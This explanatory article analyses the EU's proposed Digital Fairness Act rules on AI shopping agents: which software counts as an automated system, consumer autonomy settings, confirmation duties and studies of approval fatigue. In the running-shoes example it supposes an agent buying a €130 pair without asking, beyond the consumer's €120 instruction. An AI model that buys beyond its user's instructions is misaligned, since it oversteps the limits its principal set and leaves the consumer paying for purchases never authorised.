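# AI Shopping Agents under the EU's Proposed Digital Fairness Act

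## The proposal and the shopping agents it addresses

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is a regulation on unfair commercial practices that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed on 11 November 2026. It would replace a 2005 directive and add new rules for online business, including rules on influencer marketing, subscriptions and purchases inside video games. Articles 26 and 27 would be the first EU consumer rules written for software that concludes contracts for consumers. The DFA is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, must first agree on a text, and either may seek changes to the Commission's text.

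### What a shopping agent does

A shopping agent is software that searches for, chooses or buys products for a consumer. Simple ones have existed for years. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6* (2025), an analysis by a commercial law firm, mentions connected devices that reorder supplies such as printer ink, and virtual assistants that buy things according to settings the user has preset. Newer agents run on language models, accept instructions in ordinary words, and can use a shop's website much as a person would.

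Suppose a consumer instructs an agent to find a washing machine under €500, 60 centimetres wide, with delivery by Friday. The agent turns the instruction into search conditions and fills in whatever the consumer left out, for instance whether the €500 includes delivery. It then searches, perhaps across the open web or perhaps only among shops that have an arrangement with its provider. It compares the results using prices, measurements, delivery dates and reviews from product pages or data feeds. It ranks the candidates and either shows the consumer a shortlist or chooses one machine itself. At checkout, it puts the machine in the basket, enters the consumer's name and address, accepts the merchant's terms and places the order. Finally, it pays, typically with a card or account the consumer has linked to it.

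A person who buys the same machine without an agent looks at a screen at each of these stages. EU consumer law relies on this when it requires merchants to show buyers the price and terms before they commit. When an agent acts alone, the consumer may see only the instruction they gave it and the order confirmation.

One current example is Comet, from the American AI company Perplexity. Amazon sued in the United States over the agent's access to its systems and won a preliminary injunction, but a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, set it aside about three months before the Commission published the DFA. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the judges held, on the record before them, that the user who directs the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The ruling has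 no force in Europe and concerns computer access, not consumer contracts. But the two lawyers at the firm William Fry who wrote the article see a comparable premise in the Commission's proposal: an agent that follows a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer, and consumer law still applies when the agent does the buying.

### The people involved and the law that covers them now

EU consumer law distinguishes consumers, who buy for private purposes, from traders, who deal with them for business purposes. A purchase through an AI shopping agent usually involves two traders, the provider that makes the agent available to the consumer and the merchant that sells the product. The consumer has a contract with the provider for the use of the agent and another with the merchant for the product. Sometimes one company is both provider and merchant, as when a retailer builds a shopping assistant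 into its own app. Existing consumer law already binds providers and merchants because both are traders, though legislators did not write the rules with purchases through an agent in mind.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices by traders before, during and after a sale. It applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, including one established elsewhere. Its annex lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to expire. For any other practice, an authority must show either that it misled or pressured consumers in a way likely to affect their decisions, or that it breached a general clause covering unfair practices the specific bans miss. The usual benchmark is the average consumer, but a separate test applies to practices that reach particularly vulnerable people. Member states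 may not set weaker rules than the directive's or, in most areas, stricter ones.

The Consumer Rights Directive (CRD) of 2011 governs what merchants must tell consumers before a contract and how consumers can get out of one. Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025), another law firm's guide, lists the total price, the contract's duration and the conditions for terminating it among these disclosures, which lawyers call pre-contractual information. The CRD also gives consumers a right of withdrawal, which lets them cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. A later amendment requires merchants to offer a button for withdrawing. The order button must make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay.

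German courts have already applied these duties to automated purchasing. Amazon used to sell "dash buttons", small physical devices that reordered a household product when pressed, and the courts found that they did not properly inform the buyer of the goods and their price. Freshfields cites the case law as a warning for automated purchases generally. But the firm considers the required order button irrelevant to automated contracts and would exempt traders from providing it for them.

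### How agents came into the proposal

In May 2022 the Commission began a "fitness check", a joint evaluation of several laws, covering the UCPD, the CRD and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. It published the results on 3 October 2024. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check* (2024), the three directives were still necessary but had only partly achieved their aims online. Enforcement was weak, and traders could not turn broad principles into concrete decisions about software and interface design. The summary gave a conservative estimate of €7.9 billion a year for the harm to consumers from problems in the digital environment. Its account of current harms focused on deceptive design (interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, also called dark patterns), addictive features, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and influencers, while it treated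 automation as a future challenge for the law.

The full evaluation examined in more detail "automated contracting", meaning the use of AI and similar technology to conclude and perform contracts with varying degrees of human involvement. According to Freshfields, the Commission's staff conceded that few consumers yet used such tools and that data on actual problems were limited. The staff did have a survey in which 15% of consumers reported often ending up with unintended purchases or obligations. That figure came from ordinary shopping, so it is a reason to worry about agents but does not measure what they do. The evaluation period ended in 2023, before there was much experience with the current kind of agent.

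The staff could only reason about where problems would arise. Consumers might not know which suppliers an agent deals with or how it chooses among them, and merchants might lose business because of selection criteria that nobody can inspect. An agent might also conclude a contract that its user's consent did not cover, and some merchants, fearing disputes over such contracts, might try to keep agents off their sites. The remedies discussed in response were advance disclosure of an assistant's selection criteria, a right for consumers to use a digital assistant, and limits on contract terms that force automated purchasing on consumers or block the assistant they prefer. Freshfields read this as a case for targeted additions to existing law, and expected that automated contracts might also need exemptions from some duties.

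Pressure for explicit rules grew during 2025. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, published a paper arguing that the DFA would be outdated from the start unless it covered AI agents that carry out several steps by themselves. Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, summarised Busch's central demand as adapting existing consumer law so that it works when machines execute the transaction. The Portuguese consumer organisation DECO (2025) also wanted specific regulation. It complained that people dealing with chatbots and virtual assistants too often do not realise they have entered a contract, and it asked for forms of explicit consent suited to digital settings. Osborne Clarke instead suggested that the Commission consider clearer guidance on existing laws before adding obligations.

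The Commission's public consultation ran from 17 July to 24 October 2025. It covered four topics under digital contracts: automatic renewals, access to human customer service, cancellation, and automated contracting. The Commission suggested concrete ideas for the first three, such as reminders before a renewal. Osborne Clarke noted that, for automated contracting, the Commission asked only whether "specific measures" were needed and proposed none.

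The European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) showed little public demand for new rules on digital contracts. The Commission received 3,341 responses and analysed 1,733 of them together, after removing a few invalid ones and setting apart a campaign of 1,594. Of the 1,733, 27% wanted new binding rules on digital contracts, and 52% had no opinion or did not know. By comparison, 72% wanted such rules on deceptive design. The 709 respondents who wanted some EU action on digital contracts could choose measures from a list, and at least 61% of them supported each one. Among small and medium-sized firms, only 41% supported specific measures on automated contracting, while between 69% and 84% supported each of the other measures. That 41% is 13 firms out of 32, too few to establish much about small business in general. Among large companies and business associations,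 support for each measure was between 11% and 22%. The Commission did not claim that its respondents represented the population. Three quarters were consumers, and 38% of those consumers lived in the Netherlands.

A month after the consultation closed, the Commission adopted its 2030 Consumer Agenda, a programme for consumer policy, and promised the DFA for 2026. SCL's *European Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2025) gave deceptive design, addictive features and unfair personalisation as examples of what the act would cover, with particular attention to children. The political mandates that the Commission cites in the proposal have a similar focus. The president's instructions to the responsible commissioner concerned deceptive design, influencers, addictive products and profiling, and the Parliament's resolutions added loot boxes and in-game currencies. Shopping agents appear in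 neither list. They seem to have entered the proposal through the fitness check and its legal analysis, mostly because of problems that lawyers could foresee, with little pressure from voters or politicians.

### The three proposals of November 2026

The DFA is numbered COM(2026) 1100, and its full official title refers to fair commercial practices offline as well as online. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal repeals the UCPD but carries over its substance, including the general clause and the list of banned practices, and adds rules on the problems that the fitness check identified. Because the carried-over rules apply to high-street shops as much as to websites, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the name a misnomer in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

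The additions form a chapter of nearly twenty obligations headed "Digital fairness", which includes the articles on agents. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points to Article 5(4)(c), which automatically makes any breach of these obligations an unfair commercial practice. An authority that caught an agent provider breaking Article 26 would therefore not have to prove that the breach had misled anyone or changed a purchase.

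Two other proposals accompany the DFA. COM(2026) 1110, a directive on simplification, would amend the CRD and the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications to cut administrative work for traders. COM(2026) 1120, a regulation on enforcement, would replace the current rules on cooperation between national consumer authorities and allow the Commission itself to pursue certain cross-border infringements and impose fines.

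A directive requires each member state to achieve a result through its own law, so a consumer complaining of a misleading advertisement relies on a Spanish statute in Spain and a Polish one in Poland. A regulation applies directly, in the same words, throughout the EU. In July 2025 the European Commission had not yet decided between the two. Its *Digital Fairness Act* call for evidence, an early notice inviting comment, gave the likely form as "Directive or Regulation". The memorandum's argument for a regulation is that one text would replace 27 national versions and leave less room for diverging interpretations. In the view of the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement was the more important reason, since the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly.

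The CRD would remain a directive even after the simplification proposal. If the package passed as drafted, an EU regulation would set the rules for the agent, while the national law of the consumer's country would provide the right to return the product the agent bought.

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. The estimate covers all the proposed measures, including those on deceptive design, subscriptions and games, so it does not show how much the rules on agents would save. Two years earlier, the fitness check put the total harm at €7.9 billion, less than the new measures are now estimated to prevent, so the two estimates probably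 count different things.

Early reactions focused mostly on other parts of the proposal. Sibony and colleagues left AI agents for later study, as did Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights. Busch, a professor who had been asking for rules on shopping agents, was an exception. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert statements (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Busch called the DFA the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and its rules on shopping agents especially important, because neither the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, nor its AI Act covers such agents.

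### Articles 26 and 27 in brief

Article 26 would apply to traders that offer consumers an "automated system", the proposal's term for software that can take legally binding steps for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. According to Legal 500, the provider would have to let the consumer decide how far the agent may buy without asking. If the provider earned money from a suggested purchase or had another conflict of interest, it would have to disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation, whatever the consumer had decided earlier. Domínguez de Olazábal, writing about addictive design, has one main complaint about the DFA, which is that it leaves people to protect themselves by adjusting settings. The same complaint applies to Article 26 to the extent that it relies on the consumer's choices, though the duty on conflicts of interest would apply regardless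 of them.

Article 27 would relax the duties to provide information when a consumer's software agent deals with a merchant's automated system.

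## Which software and which businesses the rules cover

Both articles depend on the definition of an automated system in Article 3 of the proposal. Article 26 binds only traders that make such software available to consumers, so a program can meet the definition even if no trader owes its user the duties in that article.

### The elements of the definition

The definition, as Legal 500 reports it, has four elements. First, the product must be software, in whatever form it reaches the consumer. This includes apps, browsers, assistants built into a shop's website and the programs inside household appliances. It excludes a human personal shopper, and probably also a service whose staff place orders by hand while the consumer types into a chat window.

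The software must be able to act and to decide. A browser that fills in a saved address and card number acts when the consumer clicks, but it doesn't decide anything. A price comparison tool ranks offers but doesn't place orders. An agent that receives the instruction about the washing machine selects a machine and submits the order, so it does both. How much the software must decide is less clear. If a program orders the same cartridge whenever the ink falls below 10%, arguably the person who set the threshold made the decision and the program only carried it out. Lawyers writing for Legal 500 read the definition more broadly, as covering any software that can reorder household supplies unprompted, and a program needs only a simple threshold to do that.

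The actions and decisions must have legal effects for the user. A purchase has such an effect because the consumer then owes the merchant money. Contracts are only an example, so software that cancels subscriptions or withdraws from purchases would seem to qualify too. A recommendation does not change the consumer's legal position, even if it is persuasive.

Legal effect is a narrower concept than the "transactional decision", the main concept in the law on unfair practices. A transactional decision is any choice a consumer makes about whether and how to buy. As Sibony and colleagues note, the DFA would make clear that even continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A trader whose software gives misleading recommendations could therefore break the general ban on misleading practices even if it never offered an automated system.

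The effects must also fall on the software's own user. A merchant's ordering software may bind the merchant by accepting orders with no employee involved. It could also be an automated system, but its user is the merchant. Article 26 would not apply to it because the merchant does not offer it to consumers as their own tool.

Finally, the software must be able to do all this without human intervention. Software with this ability meets the condition regardless of how much a particular consumer allows it to do.

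### Agents that ask before every purchase

Under Article 26, a consumer could tell the agent to ask for approval before every contract. The agent would still be an automated system, Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech magazine CIOtrends. Legal 500 finds support for this in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before a regulation's articles), which include AI systems under human oversight.

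The structure of Article 26 makes it hard to read the definition as excluding agents that ask the consumer to approve a purchase. One of the article's duties is to show the consumer key pre-contractual information before they approve. If approval took the agent outside the definition, that duty would not apply in the situation it was written for. A provider could also avoid the rest of the article by adding a confirmation screen.

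The wording is less helpful for an agent that cannot buy alone under any setting. Suppose an agent finds the washing machine and puts it in the merchant's basket. The consumer then sees the merchant's checkout page and concludes the contract personally by pressing the order button. Read literally, the definition does not include this agent, because it needs a human to complete the purchase.

A provider might instead build its agent to always ask for approval in the agent's own app and place the order after the consumer taps "yes". Human intervention is again necessary, but the consumer may never see the merchant's page and depends on what the agent shows. The purpose of Article 26 is a good reason to include such an agent, though its provider could argue that the software needs human intervention.

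Article 29 might help an authority here. According to Sibony and colleagues, it would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter. But the provider would answer that it cannot undermine compliance with a duty it never had, so a court would still have to interpret the definition first.

### How the AI Act's definition differs

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may keep adapting after its release, but it does not have to. A recital excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people.

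Inference is the central condition in the AI Act's definition and legal effects are central in the DFA's, but neither condition appears in the other definition. The two categories therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. A shopping agent built on a language model belongs to both. A chatbot that can suggest washing machines but not order one is only an AI system. A program that orders a printer cartridge when the ink falls to a fixed level is probably only an automated system.

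Dolejš confirms that the proposal does not tie its definition to the AI Act's. He reports that the law firm Bristows concludes the proposal may therefore also cover simpler buying tools based on fixed rules. This reading fits the proposal's history, because according to Freshfields, the fitness check's concept of automated contracting already included smart contracts. These are programs that carry out an agreement automatically once set conditions are met, and they need no AI. Bristows' reading also makes the definition wider than the coverage of AI agents that Christoph Busch had called for.

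There is a good case for the wider definition. A consumer owes the same money whether a language model or a fixed rule ordered the ink, and a provider cannot avoid the duties by disputing whether its product is really AI. The German cases on Amazon's dash buttons concerned a device at least as simple. (The buttons themselves would probably fall outside the DFA's definition, because someone had to press them for each order.)

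The drawback is that makers of simple devices would take on duties designed for much more capable software. A consumer can predict what a fixed rule will do, and a printer that buys only one kind of cartridge leaves its owner few choices to control. Asking the owner to what extent the printer may buy on its own is still sensible, but less useful than it would be for an agent that can buy almost anything. Sibony and colleagues list technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour or burden a particular technology, among the aspects of the proposal that need further study. The definition does well on this point because it attaches the same duties to the same legal result.

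### Traders that offer agents to consumers

Legal 500 says Article 26 would bind retailers that offer their own shopping assistants and providers of independent agents that buy from many merchants. The retailers would owe consumers the duties of both a seller and an agent provider. An independent provider would owe the duties of an agent provider even though it is not a party to the sale. A merchant that only sells to someone else's agent would owe no duties under Article 26, but the general rules on unfair practices would still apply to it.

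The words "make available to consumers" matter when several companies contribute to one agent. If a retailer builds its assistant on a language model rented from an AI developer, Article 26 would most naturally bind the retailer alone, because the developer does not supply the assistant to consumers. Connected appliances are less straightforward, because the manufacturer usually designs the reordering function but the shop that sells the appliance also helps make the software available to consumers. Article 26 would more naturally bind the manufacturer, since the shop cannot change the settings that the article would require.

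The customer must be a consumer. If a dental practice uses an agent to order gloves and masks, the agent's provider would have no duties to the practice under Article 26, even if the same agent also serves consumers.

Like the UCPD, the regulation would apply to traders outside the EU that target consumers inside it. Perplexity, for example, would have to comply if it offered Comet to consumers in the EU. According to Dolejš, a trader's size would matter only when an authority sets a penalty, so a start-up with two employees would have to build the same controls as Amazon.

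Targeting requires more than a website that Europeans can open. In cases about which country's courts may hear a consumer's claim, the EU's Court of Justice has looked for signs that a trader meant to do business with consumers in a given country, such as the language and currency it uses. If courts applied the same test to the DFA, an American provider that markets its agent only to Americans might have no duties under it to a European who signs up anyway.

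### The exclusion of financial services

Legal 500 reports that financial services fall outside Article 26, but does not give the Commission's reasons. The CRD defines financial services as banking, credit, insurance, personal pension, investment or payment services. If the DFA uses the term in the same sense, the exclusion covers agents that open savings accounts, take out loans, buy shares or switch a consumer's car insurance.

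The exclusion most plausibly depends on what the agent buys. On that reading, a bank that offers a general shopping agent would have to follow Article 26 when the agent buys shoes, but not when it buys travel insurance. The exclusion also cannot cover every purchase that involves a payment service, because almost every online purchase does, and Article 26 would then regulate almost nothing.

Mixed purchases are more complicated. Suppose the agent buys the washing machine for €480, accepts the merchant's instalment plan and adds insurance against breakdown. Article 26 covers the machine but appears not to cover the credit agreement or the insurance policy. If the consumer had told the agent to ask before spending more than €100, the DFA would give that instruction legal backing for the machine but not for the insurance. The duty to disclose a commission and obtain the consumer's approval would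 also apply only to the machine.

Other rules would still protect the consumer. The UCPD applies to financial services and lets member states adopt stricter rules for them. The proposal keeps that option, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The proposal's ban on deceptive design, Article 10, also appears to apply to financial services, because it binds every trader with an online interface and, the blog reports, would absorb a CRD provision on financial contracts concluded at a distance.

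Sector-specific laws would fill part of the gap. Under the Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016, for example, a comparison website can count as an insurance intermediary if it earns money from the activity and customers can conclude a contract through it, directly or indirectly. The provider of an agent that compares policies and buys one could qualify as one too. It would then have to explain how it earns its money and propose only policies consistent with the customer's demands and needs. These duties are a plausible reason for the exclusion, but they do not give customers a general right to decide when software may buy without asking, the main thing Article 26 would add.

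### Five test cases

The table applies the definition and the scope of Article 26 to five products. "Clear" means the answer follows directly from the rules as Legal 500 and Dolejš report them.

| Product | Is it an automated system? | Would Article 26 apply? | Clear or inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printer that reorders ink | Yes, if it places new orders itself | Yes, probably to the manufacturer | Mostly clear; which trader is bound, and how subscriptions count, are inference |
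| A chatbot that only recommends products | No, because a recommendation has no legal effects | No | Clear |
| A browser agent that completes the checkout | Yes | Yes, to the agent's provider | Clear |
| An open-source agent that the consumer runs alone | Yes, if it can place orders | Probably not, unless a trader offers it | Inference |
| An agent that buys insurance | Yes | No, as far as the insurance is concerned | The exclusion is clear; that it includes insurance is inference |

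The browser agent is the easiest case. According to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, Amazon complained that Comet found items and made purchases on consumers' behalf. Finding an item involves a choice, and buying it creates a contract, so software that does both without help meets the definition.

Whether Article 26 covers the printer depends on the ink contract. If the printer places a separate order each time a cartridge runs low, each order creates a new obligation to pay. Under an ink subscription, the consumer concludes one contract at the start, and the printer only reports when a delivery is due. The software then helps perform that contract and does not conclude a new one, so Article 26 would have little to apply to, although the proposal's separate rules on subscriptions might cover it.

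The chatbot stays outside the rules only as long as it cannot place orders. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* similarly distinguishes chatbots from agents, which decide and act towards a goal with limited human oversight. If a software update lets the chatbot place an order after the consumer types "buy it", the discussion of agents that always ask for approval applies, and the provider would be unwise to assume that it is exempt.

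A law that places duties on traders may not cover the developers of some open-source agents. A consumer might download free code from a public repository, run it on a home computer and connect it to a shopping account. The software meets the definition because it can conclude contracts, but the volunteers who wrote it may not be traders if they did not act for business purposes. In 2018, the Court of Justice held in *Kamenova* that a person who had posted eight sales advertisements online was not automatically a trader, and that national courts must look at circumstances such as whether the selling was organised and aimed at profit. A company that publishes a free agent to attract customers for its paid services would be much easier to classify as a trader than a group of hobbyists.

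If no trader provides the agent, nobody has to offer the consumer a choice of settings or show them the price before they approve a purchase. The consumer might even be worse off than one who buys without an agent. Unless Article 27 is limited to agents that a trader provides, a merchant with its own automated system could tell the consumer less, and no provider would have to supply the missing information.

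## How consumers would choose when the agent may buy alone

If a trader provides the agent, Article 26 would require the trader to give the consumer tools for controlling it and to ask, on first use, which purchases need the consumer's approval. Legal 500 and Dolejš both describe this basic procedure, and Dolejš adds details about the tools and a record of the consumer's choice.

### Setting up the agent

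The tools would have to be easy to find and understand, and they would let the consumer set the agent's parameters, such as a budget, a shoe size, a list of merchants to avoid, or a preference for fast delivery over a low price. Dolejš does not say which of these a provider must include. If a single price slider were enough, a consumer who had received counterfeit shoes from a merchant might have no way to exclude that merchant.

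Consumers can also set such limits in conversation with agents built on language models. A chat window is easy to find, but a consumer who told the agent in March to avoid a certain shop cannot easily check in November whether the instruction still applies. A page listing all current limits would make the tools easier to understand.

On first use, the consumer would also choose one of three settings:

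- confirm every contract that the agent proposes;
- confirm only certain contracts, which the consumer defines by criteria such as a maximum price;
- confirm none, so that the agent concludes contracts alone.

Dolejš mentions a second possible criterion, which is how long the choice remains valid. For example, a consumer could let the agent buy Christmas presents alone until 24 December and have it ask again after that.

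The consumer must make this choice expressly. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to cookies. The same reasoning would rule out a setup screen with "confirm none" preselected. It is less clear what the agent may do if the consumer closes the screen without choosing, though the cautious answer is that it may search but not buy.

Providers have a reason to steer people towards full autonomy, because every request for approval is a chance for the consumer to abandon the purchase. The proposal's list of banned practices would limit this steering. According to Dolejš, ten of its 62 entries concern deceptive design, such as presenting refusal as the wrong choice or making a highlighted option look like the only one. Domínguez de Olazábal also mentions a ban on repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. A provider whose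 agent suggested full autonomy after every confirmation would risk breaking that ban. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the Commission could add further patterns through a delegated act, without waiting for Parliament and Council to pass a new law.

Design can influence an express choice even without a preselected answer. In an experiment with 40 people, reported in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues found that removing the refusal button from the first page of a cookie banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small and the decision was different, but an agent's setup screen could influence consumers in a similar way. Two of the settings need only one tap, while the setting with criteria requires the consumer to think of limits and enter them. If a provider hid that setting behind "advanced options", few people would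 probably use it.

The provider would then confirm the choice to the consumer on a durable medium, which in the CRD means something the consumer can store and later reproduce unchanged, such as a letter or an email. The Court of Justice held in *Content Services* (2012) that a link to a page on the trader's website was not enough. If the DFA uses the term the same way, a settings page that shows only the current choice would not be enough either.

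The record would be most useful in a dispute. If a consumer remembers setting a limit of €120 but the provider's system shows €1,200, an email from the day of the choice would help establish who is right. But consumers could change their choice at any time, and Dolejš mentions the record only for the initial choice. The email would prove little about a later purchase unless the provider also had to send a new one after each change.

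Changing the setting can affect only contracts the agent has not yet concluded. If the consumer switches to "confirm every contract" while the shoes are still in the basket, the agent should stop and ask. Once the agent has placed the order, the consumer would have to rely on the right of withdrawal or another remedy.

### What the agent must show before a confirmation

When a contract needs confirmation, the agent must first present key pre-contractual information, which according to Dolejš includes the price and the merchant's identity. The CRD already has a short list for orders placed through a medium with little space or time, such as a phone call: the product's main characteristics, the merchant's identity, the total price, the right of withdrawal, and the contract's duration and the conditions for ending it. A provider could reasonably use that list as a guide, though the DFA's list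 may differ.

The merchant's identity matters more here than on an ordinary website, because a consumer who buys through an agent may never see the shop. The seller could be a company outside the EU, and returning a pair of shoes to it could cost more than the shoes are worth. A consumer who sees the seller's name before approving the purchase has a chance to check where the company is based.

This information helps the consumer reject an unwanted purchase, but is less useful for recognising a poor one. Someone who sees a pair of shoes at €95 can decide whether the price is acceptable, but cannot tell that the agent overlooked the same pair at €80 unless the agent also shows the alternatives it considered or the consumer repeats the search.

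### An example with running shoes

Suppose a consumer tells an agent to buy running shoes for at most €120. The agent finds a suitable pair for €95 and another with better reviews for €130. Both prices include delivery. The example assumes that neither merchant pays the agent's provider, because such a payment would require confirmation under every setting.

The €120 is an instruction about what to buy. The consumer may have set a different limit for when the agent must ask before buying, which in this example is €100 for any purchase.

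| Setting | The pair at €95 | The pair at €130 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every contract | The agent shows the price and the merchant, and buys only if the consumer approves | The agent may suggest the pair, but needs approval both for the purchase and for exceeding the budget |
| Confirm contracts above €100 | The agent buys the pair without asking | As above |
| Confirm none | The agent buys the pair without asking | The agent does not buy the pair, because the instruction excludes it |

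A fully autonomous agent can therefore buy without the consumer's confirmation, but it must still follow the consumer's instructions. An agent that bought the pair at €130 without asking would exceed its instructions under all three settings.

The middle row assumes that a maximum price is the price up to which the agent may buy without asking. Legal 500 describes the consumer's criteria as defining the contracts that need confirmation. Read literally, that would make an agent with a €100 maximum ask before buying the cheaper pair but buy more expensive products without asking. No consumer would want that, so the first meaning is presumably the intended one. The final text should make this explicit, because developers have to program one meaning or the other.

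They also have to decide what counts towards the limit. If the shoes cost €95 and delivery costs €6, the agent would have to ask only if the limit applies to the €101 total rather than to the shoes alone. Applying it to the total is better, because that is what the consumer pays and what the CRD already requires merchants to state.

A limit for each contract also does not cap the consumer's total spending. An agent with a €100 limit could buy four pairs at €95 each in separate orders, spending €380 without asking the consumer. EU payment rules deal with a similar problem for contactless cards. A bank may skip the PIN for payments of up to €50, but only until the payments since the last check exceed €150 in total or five in number. Under Article 26, a consumer could set a comparable cap only if the provider's tools allowed it.

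### Consumer rights under full autonomy

Legal 500 reports that, under the recitals, consumers who use an agent do not waive their rights, even if they let it buy with full autonomy. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret a regulation's articles. The CRD already provides that contract terms waiving its rights do not bind consumers, so the recital would mainly help counter the argument that people who let software shop for them have accepted whatever it buys. If the shoes are defective, the consumer has the same claims against the merchant as someone who chose them in person.

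To use these rights, however, the consumer must know that a contract exists. The duty to show information before the consumer confirms a purchase does not help when the agent buys without confirmation. With shoes, the parcel makes the purchase obvious, and the 14-day withdrawal period starts only when it arrives. With a subscription to an online service, the period starts when the agent concludes the contract. The merchant must send a confirmation of the contract, but it may go to an inbox that the consumer rarely reads or that the agent manages. Neither Legal 500 nor Dolejš mentions a duty on the provider to report purchases that the consumer did not confirm.

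The express choice on first use would only partly answer DECO's complaint that people do not realise they have entered a contract. It would deal with misleading default settings, which DECO also blamed, but under full autonomy consumers could still be unaware of individual contracts, even if they knew they had authorised the agent to make them.

Consent also raises a legal problem. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, the think tank CERRE's summary of a paper that Christoph Busch wrote for it in July 2026, points out that EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that they must pay. Whether an agent can do this for them is unresolved. The "confirm none" setting makes sense only if the agent can give the acknowledgement, or if the consumer's choice on first use covers all later purchases. The CRD requires the acknowledgement, while the setting would be part of the DFA, so courts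 may have to reconcile the two if legislators do not.

According to Busch's statement in Busch and colleagues, the proposal would let a free trial become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed this at the end of the trial, after receiving a reminder. An agent with full autonomy might sign up for a trial and later receive the reminder itself. If it could also give the confirmation, the rule would no longer protect people from subscriptions they have forgotten.

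### Whether people pay attention to confirmations

An agent that makes four purchases a week would ask for about 200 confirmations a year under the strictest setting. People who have approved a long series of sensible purchases may start to tap "yes" without reading. An agent that rarely asks avoids this problem, but its user may not notice for weeks that it has misunderstood an instruction.

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents came into everyday use earlier than in shopping. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high approval rate may reflect such fatigue, but users would also approve most requests if most were reasonable.

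Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of real sessions with the same agent to compare new and experienced users. New users let the agent carry out every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Part of the difference could also arise because people who trust the agent are more likely to keep using it.

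Consumers may likewise move towards giving a shopping agent full autonomy as they get used to it, and the right to change the setting at any time would make this easy. Watching an agent and interrupting it is harder in shopping than in programming. A programmer can correct a long task halfway through, but a shopping agent can place an order in seconds, while the consumer is doing something else.

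*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested tasks closer to shopping. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent first drew up a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the experiment varied whether participants could take part in each stage. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. When a plan merely looked plausible, participants easily misjudged how far they could trust the agent. This is worrying for Article 26, because a wrong purchase will often look plausible too. A confirmation screen with the right brand, a fair price and a known merchant may still show road-running shoes when the consumer wanted trail shoes.

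These studies do not measure how often consumers would approve a mistaken purchase. To find out, researchers could have a shopping agent propose some orders with deliberate errors, such as the wrong size, and count how many participants noticed. They could also vary how many correct orders came first, to see whether attention declines.

Until there is such evidence, the setting with criteria looks like the most sensible choice for most people, because it can limit confirmations to the purchases that matter. Price alone is a poor way to identify them. Under a €100 limit, an agent could probably take out an €8 monthly subscription, which costs €96 in the first year, or place a €30 order with a fraudulent shop without asking. Providers could offer better criteria, such as requiring confirmation for any subscription or any purchase from an unfamiliar merchant.

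### How much work the rules leave to consumers

Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi) complained that the DFA leaves people to protect themselves. The complaint was mainly about Article 17, which covers addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. It was not about Article 26, since the piece explicitly leaves the rules on AI agents for separate analysis.

Article 17 would largely require companies to provide an off switch. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made consent choices difficult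 to navigate and the resulting frustration became an argument against privacy law.

Busch took a more favourable view on the same day, 13 November, in a statement for the Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists. Busch wrote that the rules on shopping agents are meant to ensure that consumers have control over automated purchasing decisions. This is the aim of the rules, not evidence that they would achieve it. Busch is also not a detached observer, since Dolejš notes that the Commission's impact assessment cites Busch's work on AI agents. The two commentators do disagree about Article 17, because Busch welcomed the option to switch off addictive features.

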